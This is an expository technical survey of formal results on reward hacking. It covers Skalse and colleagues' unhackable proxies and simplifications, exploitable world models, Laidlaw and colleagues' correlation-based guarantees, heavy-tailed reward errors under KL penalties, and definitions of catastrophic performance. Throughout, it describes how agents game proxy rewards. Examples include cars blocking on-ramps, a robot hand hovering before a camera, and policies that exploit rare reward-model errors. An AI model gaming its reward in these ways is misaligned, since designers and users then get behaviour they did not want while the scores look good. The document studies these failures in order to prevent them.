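The proof fails at the step that requires a path from R₁ to −R₁ avoiding the trivial rewards. When the policies' visit counts lie on a line, a single equation defines the trivial rewards, which is that two of the policies have equal returns. This equation defines a hyperplane with R₁ on one side and −R₁ on the other, so every path between them must cross it. The printed proof counts one equation too many because it treats the policies' common return as fixed, when it can take any value. If the visit counts of three policies are not on a line, there are two equations, and the set they define is too small to separate R₁ from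 −R₁, so a path can go around it.

The 2026 paper calls the oversight minor, which is true for the set of all deterministic policies because they lie on one line only if the environment has a single state and two actions. The condition matters more when comparing just two policies, such as a model before and after training.

### Simplifications

Unhackable proxies may break ties as well as create them. For a robot with true reward [1, 1, 1], the proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable, but it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the kitchen, and the owner values these equally. Skalse and colleagues reserve the word "simplification" for a reward function that only creates ties. R₂ is a simplification of R₁ on a policy set if all of the following hold:

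- whenever R₁ ranks one policy strictly below another, R₂ ranks it below or level;
- whenever R₁ ties two policies, R₂ ties them too;
- R₂ ties at least one pair that R₁ does not.

The proxy [1, 1, 1] is a simplification of [1, 1.5, 2], because the eight policies all have different true returns and the proxy gives some of them equal returns without reversing the order of any pair. If R₂ simplifies R₁ and R₃ simplifies R₂, then R₃ also simplifies R₁, so a designer working in steps needn't check each result against the original. This does not hold for unhackable proxies in general.

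Giving two policies equal returns can force other policies to tie as well. Suppose the owner stops caring whether the robot cleans the attic, provided that it cleans the other two rooms. The policies "all three" and "bedroom and kitchen" then have equal returns, which is possible only if the attic's reward is 0. A reward of 0 also ties "attic" with "none", and every other pair that differs only in the attic. Skalse and colleagues picture the eight policies as the corners of a cube, which flattens into a square when the attic's reward is 0.

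Theorem 3 is a test for whether a given true reward has any non-trivial simplification on a finite policy set:

1. Group the policies by their true return.
2. In each group, choose one policy and subtract its visit counts from those of every other policy in the group.
3. Count the independent directions among all these differences, taking the groups together. Call the number T.
4. Count the independent directions in which visit counts differ across the whole policy set. Call this number D.
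5. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when T is at most D − 2.

A simplification must keep every tie, so it can't give any weight to the T directions that separate tied policies. It can therefore vary in only D − T dimensions. The true reward takes up one of these, and moving along it only rescales the reward or flips its sign. If there is a second dimension, we can turn the reward towards its negative while keeping all the old ties, as in the proof of Theorem 2, and stop when the first new tie appears.

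The robot with true reward [1, 1, 1] fails the test. Its returns are sums over rooms, so we can use the list of cleaned rooms in place of visit counts, and D is 3. The ties between single rooms give two independent directions (swapping the attic for the bedroom or for the kitchen), so T is at least 2, which is more than D − 2 = 1. A simplification would have to reward all three rooms equally, so it would rank the policies as the true reward does, reverse that ranking or be trivial. This robot therefore has a safe proxy, [1, 1, 0], but no simplification.

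Corollary 3 of the 2022 paper covers the case in which no two policies have the same true return, so T is zero. It states that a non-trivial simplification always exists if there are at least two policies. This needs the same correction as Theorem 2. With two policies, the only possible tie is the trivial one, and when the policies' visit counts lie on a line, a tie between any two different visit counts makes all the policies tie.

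The cause is that the paper defines the dimension D as the number of independent visit-count vectors, but the test works only if D counts the independent *differences* between them, which is one fewer. For example, two policies with different visit counts give two independent vectors but only one difference. If D counts differences, Theorem 3 is correct, and Corollary 3 holds for every set of policies whose visit-count vectors don't all lie on one line.

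### All the rankings in a two-state environment

Skalse and colleagues work through an environment with a left state and a right state. In either state, the agent can choose to be in the left or the right state at the next step. It starts in each with probability 1/2, and γ is 0.5. There are four deterministic policies, with these visit counts:

| Policy | In left, choose left | In left, choose right | In right, choose left | In right, choose right |
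| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go left | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Go right | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Four policies can be put in 24 strict orders. Skalse and colleagues found by computer search that reward functions can produce only 12 of them.

This is because the rows of visit counts for Go left and Go right add up to 1.5 times the row for Stay plus 0.5 times the row for Switch. Returns are linear in visit counts, so they satisfy the same equation under every reward function. For instance, no reward function can rank both Go left and Go right above both Stay and Switch.

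We can list every possible order with this equation. If Go right is better than Go left, we can shift and rescale the reward so that Go left returns 0 and Go right returns 1. If Stay then returns s, Switch must return 2 − 3s, so s determines the whole ranking.

| Return of Stay | Order from worst to best | New tie at the upper end of the range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0 | Stay, Go left, Go right, Switch | Stay and Go left |
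| 0 to 1/3 | Go left, Stay, Go right, Switch | Go right and Switch |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | Go left, Stay, Switch, Go right | Stay and Switch |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | Go left, Switch, Stay, Go right | Go left and Switch |
| 2/3 to 1 | Switch, Go left, Stay, Go right | Stay and Go right |
| Above 1 | Switch, Go left, Go right, Stay | Go left and Go right (in the limit) |

These six orders and their mirror images make up the 12. Each order has exactly two non-trivial simplifications, one at either end of its range. (The lower end of the top row is again a tie between Go left and Go right.) Skalse and colleagues also count the orders with a tie in the workshop version of the paper, which brings the total to 24 realisable orders.

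A designer cannot always merge two neighbouring policies in a ranking. Suppose the order from worst to best is Go left, Stay, Go right, Switch. The designer can merge the two worst policies. For example, rewards of 0 for left and 3 for right in the left state, and 2 for left and 1 for right in the right state, give returns of 1, 1, 3 and 5. The designer can also merge the two best policies, but cannot merge Stay with Go right, because these tie only when Switch is the worst policy, and here it has to remain the best.

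Once two policies have been merged, no further merger is possible. Skalse and colleagues found that any reward that ties three of the policies also ties the fourth. The corrected Theorem 3 gives the same result. D is 2, so a further simplification would require T to be 0, but a single tie makes it 1. Under the paper's definition of dimension, D would be 3, and the theorem would wrongly imply a further simplification that their own search ruled out.

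### Two infinite sets

Neither Theorem 1 nor Theorem 2 applies to infinite policy sets that have no volume. Skalse and colleagues give one example in which simplification succeeds and one in which it fails. Both fit the three-action setting with true rewards 3, 2 and 0, and in both the designer tries to merge actions b and c by using proxy rewards of 1, 0 and 0.

Suppose the set contains "always a" and every mixture of b and c. The true return per step is 3 for "always a" and between 0 and 2 for the mixtures. The proxy gives 1 to "always a" and 0 to every mixture, so it ranks the mixtures as equal but never reverses the true order of any two policies.

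Adding the mixtures of a with b and of a with c makes the set the outline of a triangle. An even mixture of a and c earns 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward, while "always b" earns 0 and 2, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite order. No other proxy would help, because only the trivial simplification remains.

The outline has no volume, but it contains every mixture of the best policy with the worst, and the coin-toss proof in the last section needed only these mixtures. The result therefore depends on which mixtures the agent can choose, rather than on whether the set of policies has volume. Skalse and colleagues describe their characterisation of infinite sets as incomplete.

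### Wrong rewards and wrong world models

An agent can also be misled about what its actions lead to. Many systems plan or train inside a world model, a learned simulation that predicts which state will follow each action. The return multiplies rewards by visit counts, which a faulty world model gets wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines two world models as an exploitable pair if, with the reward held fixed, they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. This mirrors Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable pair of rewards.

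The 2022 proof doesn't work for two world models, because it represents each policy as one point in the space of visit counts and compares two directions in that space. With two models, the same policy has two different sets of visit counts. The 2026 paper therefore uses action probabilities. Each return is a ratio of two polynomials in these probabilities, rather than a linear function, because finding a policy's return means solving a system of linear equations. Such functions are smooth, so each return has a gradient, the direction in which changing the action probabilities raises the return fastest.

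Consider the gradients of two returns, J₁ and J₂, at some policy whose surroundings also belong to the policy set.

- If the gradients point along different lines, some direction raises J₁ and lowers J₂. A small step forwards and a small step backwards along it give two policies that form a reversal.
- If they point in exactly opposite directions, a step along either one does the same.
- If they point the same way at every policy in an open region, J₁ and J₂ rank all policies identically, even outside the region. This is the hard part of the proof. It relies on the fact that such smooth functions can't be aligned in one region and misaligned in another.

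On any policy set with some volume, two returns that are neither trivial nor equivalent must rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This is Theorem 1 when the returns differ in their reward, and a new result when they differ in their world model. In both cases, it still holds if we keep only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

In the three-action example with the proxy 1, 1, 0, raising the probability of a at c's expense gains 3 under the true reward and 1 under the proxy, and doing the same for b gains 2 and 1. The gradients are therefore (3, 2) and (1, 1), which aren't aligned. Moving 0.1 of probability from a to b and 0.02 from c to b raises the proxy by 0.02 and lowers the true reward by 0.06. But an agent that follows the proxy's gradient raises a and b equally, which increases both rewards. Misaligned gradients imply that a harmful direction exists, but training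 takes it only if something else pushes it that way or the angle between the gradients exceeds 90 degrees.

Theorem 2's guarantee of a safe, non-equivalent pair for finite policy sets does not extend to world models. Its proof turns a reward into its negative, but a world model consists of probabilities, which have no negative. The paper gives a counterexample with two states and three policies. One policy earns the full reward in both states, another earns nothing in either, and the third earns the full reward in only one. The policies have the same order under every world model, so all world models are equivalent and no safe, non-equivalent pair exists.

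This counterexample is harmless, since no world model could mislead a designer choosing between those three policies. It rules out a general theorem but doesn't show that finite sets are dangerous. The paper leaves open which finite sets have a safe pair and suggests that a simple answer is unlikely.

### A tolerance and a safe horizon

The 2026 paper also defines a version of exploitability with a tolerance ε. Two world models are ε-exploitable if they rank two policies in opposite orders and the gap between the policies is larger than ε under *both* models.

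The paper's next question is how far ahead an agent can plan before such a reversal becomes possible. The effective horizon, h = 1/(1 − γ), measures how far ahead the agent plans. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The model error, δ, is the largest share of probability, over all states and actions, that the two models assign to different next states. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The calculation rests on a result by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. At each step, the two models agree about at least a share 1 − δ of where the agent goes. After t steps they still agree about at least (1 − δ)^t, and the rest can change the reward at that step by at most 1. Adding up the discounted differences shows that the two returns of any policy differ by at most

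B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

If two policies formed a reversal with both gaps above ε, the errors in their returns would have to add up to more than 2ε. Each error is at most B, so this can't happen while B ≤ ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon:

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For a tolerance of 1 and a model error of 0.01, this is (2 + √400)/2 = 11. We can check it against B, which is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1. With the tolerance fixed at 1, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ:

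| Model error δ | Safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 |
| 0.0001 | 101 |

Making the world model a hundred times more accurate lets the agent plan only about ten times further ahead. Errors in the reward shorten the safe horizon less. If the world model is perfect but each reward may be off by up to 0.01, Lobel and Parr's bound reduces to 0.01 × h, and the same argument gives a safe horizon of 100 instead of 11. Each step adds only 0.01 to this bound, whereas an error in the world model can leave the agent in the wrong state for the rest of the episode.

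Even with a tolerance of 1, a change of policy that looks like a slight improvement in the world model can cause a true loss of more than 1, because the definition ignores reversals in which either gap is small. The argument only rules out losses of 2 or more.

The safe horizon can't be improved in general, because the paper constructs a pair of models that reaches the bound exactly. For a particular pair, though, the bound can be very pessimistic. In two exploitable examples with γ = 0.9, where returns range from 0 to 10, the largest tolerances at which the models were still exploitable were 0.66 and 4.35, compared with bounds of 8.79 and 8.52.

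### What a designer can use

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must prevent reward gaming by limiting the set of possible policies or by limiting optimisation. Theorem 2 is weak support for limiting the policies. Its proof starts from the true reward, so a designer who could follow it wouldn't need a proxy. The theorem also guarantees very little simplification. An environment with ten states and four actions has 4¹⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies, and the proxy may differ from the true reward only by giving a few of them equal value. In his own summary of the paper, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Joar Skalse writes that the safe proxy can be a tiny perturbation of the true reward, so he considers the result "unlikely to be very helpful in practice".

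Neural networks don't choose from a finite set of policies, because their action probabilities vary continuously with their weights. Even if a network has too few weights for Theorem 1 to apply, the argument about small steps still applies directly to the weights. If, at some setting of the weights, the gradients of the proxy return and the true return are both non-zero and don't point the same way, some small adjustment raises one return and lowers the other. A proxy that is safe for the network would have to avoid this at every setting. If the finished network always takes its most probable action, the set of deployed policies is finite, but training still moves through stochastic policies.

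Finite sets of policies arise when a designer uses a proxy only to choose between finished policies, such as five saved copies of a network from different points in training. There are ten pairs to compare, and the proxy is safe if it doesn't reverse the true order of any pair. People might be able to check this by evaluating the five copies directly, but they would then have little need for the proxy.

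A guarantee for a small set of policies can also sound stronger than it is. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a corollary that its repaired proxy is unhackable by the definition of Skalse and colleagues. The proof shows only that the policy optimal for the repaired proxy has at least as high a true return as a reference policy. This is useful to know about the end of a training run, but it doesn't limit how bad the policies between those two can be.

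## Proofs that measure gaming against a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues choose a reference policy that people already find acceptable and ask whether optimising the proxy leads to a worse policy. They don't require the proxy to rank every pair of policies correctly. In a traffic simulation, the reference policy might imitate human drivers. For a language model, it is usually the model before any training on rewards.

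### The definition

Under this definition, a proxy reward is a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is above zero, measured over state-action pairs weighted by how often the reference policy visits them. It is hackable if some policy that is optimal for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

In a traffic example, the designers want short commutes and reward a high average speed. Among human drivers, higher average speeds come with shorter commutes, so speed is a correlated proxy. But a fleet of autonomous cars can raise the average by blocking the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely, and the true return falls far below that of human driving.

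A proxy counts as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers imagine typical behaviour and write a reward that fits it, so a proxy should match the true reward on that behaviour but may be badly wrong elsewhere. Reward models also fit this description if they learn from the reference policy's outputs and predict well on similar ones. The true reward with its sign flipped doesn't count as a proxy, because its correlation with the true reward is negative. A mediocre result is gaming only if it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

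The definition also excludes some cases that look like gaming. In the Track and Lagoon example, suppose the reference policy is Race, which always stays on the Track. Race visits only one state-action pair, so neither reward varies and their correlation is undefined. The definition can be applied only when both rewards vary under the reference policy.

Whether a proxy is hackable in the new sense can depend on the reference policy. Take the three actions a, b and c, with true rewards 3, 2 and 0 and proxy rewards 1, 1 and 0. This pair is hackable under the definition by Skalse and colleagues if the agent can mix actions. Relative to a reference policy that picks all three actions equally often, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.94. That policy earns a true reward of 1.67 per step, while every policy that is optimal for the proxy earns at least 2, so the proxy is not hackable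 in the new sense. If the reference policy instead plays a 90 percent of the time and c otherwise, the correlation rises to 1, but the proxy becomes hackable because the reference policy earns 2.7 and always playing b, which is optimal for the proxy, earns only 2.

A high correlation therefore does not prevent gaming by itself. Suppose a reference policy flips a fair coin on the Track and leaves the Lagoon as soon as it arrives. The only action that the proxy rewards incorrectly is staying in the Lagoon, and this policy never takes it, so the correlation is again exactly 1. Circle is still the best policy under the proxy, but its true return is zero.

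### A guaranteed gain

Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues limits the damage by taking into account how far the new policy has moved. It measures this distance with the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures (the visit counts, rescaled to add up to 1). If μ is the new policy's occupancy measure and μ₀ the reference policy's, then

χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀, summed over all state-action pairs.

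Because the divergence formula divides by μ₀, the divergence is large when a policy often does what the reference policy rarely does. In a problem with a single decision, always choosing an action that the reference policy chooses with probability p gives a divergence of 1/p − 1, which is 1 when p = 1/2 and 999 when p = 1/1000.

The theorem applies to every policy that visits only state-action pairs which the reference policy sometimes visits:

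true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)] / r.

Each gain is the improvement in a reward over the reference policy, divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. The square root term is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and it shrinks as the correlation approaches 1.

For a correlation of 0.8 and a divergence of 1, the penalty is √0.36 = 0.6. A proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations then guarantees a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375. A proxy gain of 0.5 gives a lower bound of −0.125, so the theorem does not rule out a small loss.

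To prove the theorem, we shift and rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. We then write the proxy as r times the true reward plus a remainder with mean 0 and variance 1 − r². When the policy changes, the proxy gain equals r times the true gain plus the change in the average remainder. This change is a sum of remainders multiplied by changes in visits, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most the remainder's standard deviation times √χ². The worst case occurs when the new policy moves its visits exactly to where the proxy overrates the true reward. Subtracting this bound from the proxy gain and dividing by r gives the theorem.

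A less correlated proxy gives a weaker guarantee, even though the bound divides by r, because the same inequality caps the proxy gain at √χ². With a divergence of 1, the guarantee is at most 0.5 for a correlation of 0.8 and about 0.05 for a correlation of 0.1.

This cap also makes the theorem easier to interpret. A policy has a positive guarantee only if its proxy gain exceeds a share of √χ² that rises as the correlation falls. The share is 31 percent at a correlation of 0.95, 60 percent at 0.8, 87 percent at 0.5 and 98 percent at 0.2. So with a weak proxy, almost every departure from the reference policy has to raise proxy reward.

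To try this on the Track and the Lagoon, suppose the reference policy still flips a fair coin on the Track but stays in the Lagoon with probability 0.1 at each step. Staying in the Lagoon now accounts for about 2 percent of its visits, and the correlation is 0.72.

| Policy | Chi-squared divergence | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | 1.53 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 1.24 |
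| Circle | 11.63 | 1.70 | −0.93 | −0.81 |

The proxy ranks Circle above Race, while the guarantee correctly ranks Race above Circle. The guarantee is also very conservative, since it covers almost none of Race's real improvement.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every correlation below 1 there is an environment in which some policy improves on the reference policy under both rewards, but no policy has a positive guarantee. In their example for a correlation of 0.5, three outcomes are equally common under the reference policy. Their true rewards are 1, −1 and 0, their proxy rewards are 1, 0 and −1, and the agent can only replace the second outcome with the first. Doing so every time gives a true gain of 0.82 and a proxy gain of 0.41, but the penalty is 0.71, which exceeds the proxy gain. Doing it less often doesn't help, because the gain and the penalty shrink in proportion.

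They also claim that for every correlation there is an environment in which maximising the guarantee leads to a truly optimal policy. This is true, but the printed proof mistakenly halves the divergence, and its example works only for correlations above 0.5. A different example works for any correlation r. Suppose the reference policy chooses evenly between two actions with proxy rewards of 1 and −1, and the true reward is r times the proxy plus noise that the agent can't influence. Always choosing the better action gives a proxy gain equal to √χ², so its guarantee is positive for any r.

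In practice, someone has to supply r, and calculating it requires knowing the true reward on at least a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. If the estimate of r is too high, the penalty is too small and the guarantee fails.

### Why similar actions are not enough

Developers of language models usually compare two policies by their action probabilities, which is easier than comparing them by their visit counts. But small differences in action add up over time. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a policy in a simulation of diabetes treatment that differs from its reference policy mainly in giving slightly less insulin, because the proxy counts the cost of insulin. The two policies look alike at any single moment, but the lower doses let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

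Their Theorem A.5 generalises this to any penalty that increases with the average divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, for any divergence in a broad family that includes KL and chi-squared. For every such penalty and every correlation below 1, there is an environment in which some policy raises the penalised proxy return but has a lower true return than the reference policy.

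The proof uses four states, illustrated here with a correlation of 0.5 between the proxy and the true reward. The agent spends three quarters of the time in states where the two rewards agree and its actions have no effect. The rest of the time, it is in a good state (true reward 1, proxy −1) or a bad state (true reward −1, proxy 1), and it can move from good to bad but not back. The discount factor is 0.99. The reference policy leaves the good state with a probability of 1 percent per step, and the new policy with 2 percent.

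The new policy spends a third of the remaining quarter in the good state, whereas the reference policy spent half of it there. Its true return falls from 0 to −0.083 and its proxy return rises by the same amount, while the average KL divergence between the action probabilities is only 0.0003. If we raise the discount factor to 0.999 and make both probabilities ten times smaller, the loss in true return stays the same and the average divergence falls by a factor of ten. A fixed penalty on this average will therefore eventually become too weak.

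The chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures stays near 0.028 in both versions. The penalty in Theorem 5.1 is then about 0.145, more than the proxy gain of 0.083, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the new policy.

Part of the failure comes from averaging over time steps. The sum of the discounted KL divergences is about 0.03 in both versions and doesn't vanish. This matters for language models because their training usually penalises the divergence of a whole response. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if we treat the response as a single action, closeness of actions and closeness of occupancy measures are the same thing. If we treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, the summed KL divergence between action probabilities still equals the KL divergence between occupancy measures, since only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. They expect the two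 kinds of closeness to differ when training involves multi-turn conversations or tool use.

### Rare outputs with enormous errors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train a chatbot on a reward model, penalises KL divergence rather than chi-squared divergence. The KL divergence of a new distribution P from a reference distribution Q is

KL = Σ P · ln(P/Q).

If a response becomes ten million times more likely, the logarithm in this formula is only about 16, whereas the chi-squared divergence contains the full factor of ten million. A policy can therefore make a few extraordinary responses much more common with only a small increase in KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* when this makes the penalty ineffective.

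They write the proxy as the true reward plus an error, and what matters is how quickly large values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, so that multiplying it by e^(tx) gives infinity in the limit for every t > 0. Their Theorem 1 then reads: *for any heavy-tailed distribution Q, any number M and any ε > 0, there is a distribution P with a mean above M whose KL divergence from Q is below ε.*

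The proof raises the probability of values above some threshold t to c/t, so these values contribute at least c to the mean. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased. For a heavy-tailed distribution, this product tends to zero as t grows through a suitable sequence of thresholds.

For example, suppose that under the reference policy the proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for every x above 1. Its mean is 1.5 and its standard deviation is 0.87. The new policy raises the probability that the proxy reward exceeds t to 10/t and otherwise behaves as before.

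| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, reference policy | Chance of exceeding t, new policy | New mean | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 16.5 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 16.5 | 0.020 | 1 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 16.5 | 0.0024 | 10 million |

The mean rises elevenfold in every row, while the KL divergence approaches zero. If the extreme values are errors independent of response quality, the true return doesn't change. Kwa and colleagues show, without assuming this independence, that when the true reward is not heavy-tailed, its mean must approach the reference policy's as the KL divergence goes to zero. They also extend the result to language models, where there are policies with an arbitrarily high proxy return, an arbitrarily small KL divergence and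 no real improvement.

Light-tailed rewards behave very differently. If the proxy in the example had a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, raising its mean by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 150. The divergence in the bottom row, 0.0024, could raise the mean by at most 0.06.

Limiting the chi-squared divergence rules out the construction in the table, because the proxy gain can't exceed √χ² standard deviations. A gain of 15 therefore needs a divergence of at least 300. This bound requires a finite standard deviation. If the probability of exceeding x fell like 1/x^1.5, the variance would be infinite, the correlation in Theorem 5.1 would be undefined, and the same construction would drive the chi-squared divergence to zero as well.

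Kwa and colleagues also consider the case where the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed. If the true reward is also unbounded and the proxy has a continuous distribution, the true return of the optimal policy grows without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed. For example, if the true reward and the error both follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and β is the weight of the penalty, the optimal policy raises the average of each by 1/β. Relaxing the penalty from 1 to 0.1 therefore raises the true return from 1 to 10 above the reference policy. Under slightly stronger conditions, they find the same contrast between light and heavy tails when an optimiser keeps only the responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, then raises the threshold. With heavy-tailed, independent errors, the kept responses are eventually no better than average.

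The paper acknowledges that independence probably fails in practice, because a response that tricks a reward model may well be worse than average. In that case, even light tails would not help.

It is also unclear how often training would find the harmful policies in the theorem. Under a fixed KL penalty, other policies can also score highly, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the proxy return and the KL divergence would keep growing, which leaves room for real improvement. They worry more about a cap on KL divergence. Under a cap, a policy can make its few exploits more extreme without increasing the divergence, and once the proxy return is very large, it can score higher by giving up ordinary quality to leave more of the allowed divergence for exploits.

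A reward model for texts of limited length has finitely many inputs, so strictly speaking its rewards can't be heavy-tailed. But this offers little protection if the largest rewards are big enough. Capping the rewards in the table at a million would hardly change it, though a low cap would help. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues sampled seemed to be light-tailed, which suggests that this failure is more of a risk for future rewards than an explanation of gaming in those models.

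### When the reference policy is weak

A chi-squared limit that blocks strange behaviour also blocks unusually good behaviour, because the divergence depends only on how rare a behaviour is under the reference policy. This is a serious objection to such limits if the agent is meant to become much better than its starting point.

Suppose the range of the rewards prevents the proxy return from rising by more than 3 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8, a positive guarantee then requires √χ² to be below 5 and the divergence to be below 25. For a single decision, this means the agent can't always take an action that the reference policy takes less than about 4 percent of the time. Long responses make things worse. If a language model assigns a probability of 90 percent to each of the 100 tokens in a good answer, it writes that answer about once in 37,600 attempts. A policy that always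 writes it has a divergence of about 37,600, although every token was already the obvious choice. (The divergence is smaller if many different answers are equally good and the policy spreads its probability over them.)

The theorem does allow large improvements if the rewards vary mainly because of rare successes. For example, a reference policy might solve a problem once in a million attempts, and the proxy might reward only solutions. A policy that always solves the problem would then raise the proxy by about 1,000 standard deviations, while the penalty at a correlation of 0.8 would be only 600. But to establish that correlation, someone would have to examine the rare successes, and collecting them would take millions of attempts. If the reference policy never succeeds, the theorem does not apply.

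A good reference policy makes the guarantee more useful. Laidlaw and colleagues note that if the reference policy is within ε standard deviations of the best possible true return, then a policy with a guaranteed gain of G is within ε − G standard deviations of it. If the reference policy is poor, a policy can be guaranteed to improve on it and still perform badly.

### The worst true reward that fits the correlation

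Theorem 5.1 uses an inequality that can be loose. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst case exactly. They consider every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy and a fixed mean and standard deviation under the reference policy, and choose the policy whose return is highest under the least favourable one. The mean and standard deviation turn out not to affect which policy is best. In the same units as before, the smallest possible true gain is

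r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²),

where g is the proxy gain. The total change in visits has size √χ², and a part of size g lies in the proxy's own direction. The correlation fixes what that part is worth in true reward. The worst case can only exploit the rest, which has size √(χ² − g²), so the formula subtracts g² from the divergence.

With a correlation of 0.8, a divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, the guaranteed true gain rises from 0.375 to 0.46. If the proxy gain is 0.5 instead, it rises only from −0.125 to −0.12. In the Track and Lagoon example, Circle's worst case improves from −0.93 to −0.83, close to its actual result of −0.81.

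Liu and colleagues call the earlier guarantee, Theorem 5.1, weak against an adversarial choice of reward, and their own formula gives a value at least as high for every policy. But both formulas equal zero under the same condition, g = √((1 − r²) · χ²), so they give a positive guarantee for exactly the same policies. The new formula improves the estimate of how much a policy gains or loses, which can lead training to a different policy.

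It also applies only to state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. The correlation doesn't constrain the true reward on other pairs, so the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily low. Liu and colleagues partly address this for designers who know that the true reward is a weighted sum of certain features, such as speed and waiting time, but are unsure of the weights. Assuming this form shrinks the set of possible true rewards, and the weights of the worst one show where the policy is vulnerable.

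### Correcting the proxy by comparison

All these guarantees restrict the policy and leave the proxy unchanged. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* still uses the reference policy as a standard but changes the proxy. In each round, its algorithm trains a policy on the current proxy, collects human comparisons of that policy's behaviour with the reference policy's, and learns a correction to add to the proxy. The paper proves that once the optimal policy stops changing between rounds, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's, so the repaired proxy does not lead to reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it.

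The theorem assumes that people comparing two runs prefer the one with less regret, meaning the one whose actions fell less far short of optimal, and that the repaired proxy reproduces all of these preferences. A new policy that is optimal for the repaired proxy takes only actions that are optimal under that proxy, so the proxy can't rank any run of the reference policy strictly above a run of the new policy. Since the proxy matches people's preferences, people can't prefer the reference policy's run either. Every run of the new policy therefore has no more true regret than any run of the reference policy, and the new policy's average true return is at least as high.

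This needs neither a correlation nor a limit on divergence, so it allows large improvements over a weak reference policy. But it requires people to compare every run that one policy could produce with every run of the other, without error, and to judge by regret rather than by the total reward of each run. The paper calls the assumption about regret strong for comparisons of full runs, and its simulated judges use noisy comparisons of total reward instead.

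The paper also bounds how much true return the learner loses over T rounds compared with always using the best policy. For a version of the learner that seeks out informative comparisons, the total loss grows roughly as √T, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the average loss per round. This result allows for noisy preferences but assumes that a run's true return is a weighted sum of known features.

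### Definitions without a reference policy

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) defines reward hacking as occurring when the proxy reward is much higher than the true reward for at least one state-action pair. This definition is easier to state than a condition on returns, but it's a poor test for gaming because "much higher" has no threshold and the agent may never visit that pair.

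Adding the same number to every proxy reward can also change the verdict without changing the ranking of policies. In the Track and Lagoon example, if we subtract 3 from every proxy reward, staying in the Lagoon earns 0, staying on the Track earns −2 and moving earns −3. The proxy no longer exceeds the true reward anywhere, but Circle is still the best policy under the proxy.

Singha also measures a policy's misalignment by the average absolute gap between the two rewards over the state-action pairs it visits. This measure does depend on behaviour, but the constant shift still changes it. The proposed remedy gives rewards less weight where an ensemble of learned value estimates disagrees or where human ratings vary. It assumes that large gaps coincide with high uncertainty of one kind or the other. This assumption could fail in cases like the simulated robot hand that hovered in front of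 the camera, because people who see the same misleading picture may all give the same wrong rating.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to the freedom Laidlaw and colleagues leave in choosing the reference policy. If the reference policy is very good, a policy can perform worse than it and still do plenty of good. A single threshold also doesn't distinguish a policy that falls just short from one that causes a disaster.

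They propose two fixed points instead. The baseline value is the expected true return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the expected true return of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with what people want. To make this precise, they take the probability distribution over sequences with the shortest computer program and make it independent of the true reward. A performance V is then η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

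V ≤ η · (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) · (baseline value).

At η = 0, the outcome is no better than if the agent had been absent, and at η = 1, the agent has wiped out all the advantage that the world, as people have shaped it, has over one that ignores their wishes. A robot that knocks over a vase brings the value below the baseline, but only by a tiny fraction of that advantage.

In a 48-by-48 gridworld, Marklund and colleagues calculate a baseline value of about 7.8 and an orthogonal value of 0, so a return of 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic. About 4.1 of the baseline value comes from the good state people have already put the world in, and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make. Their more realistic example is the building game Minecraft. A short program can fill the map with random blocks or with air, but it is too short to describe the city that a player has spent years building.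 Its typical output contains no city, but it also contains none of the things the player would hate most, so the orthogonal value is far better than what a malicious agent could bring about.

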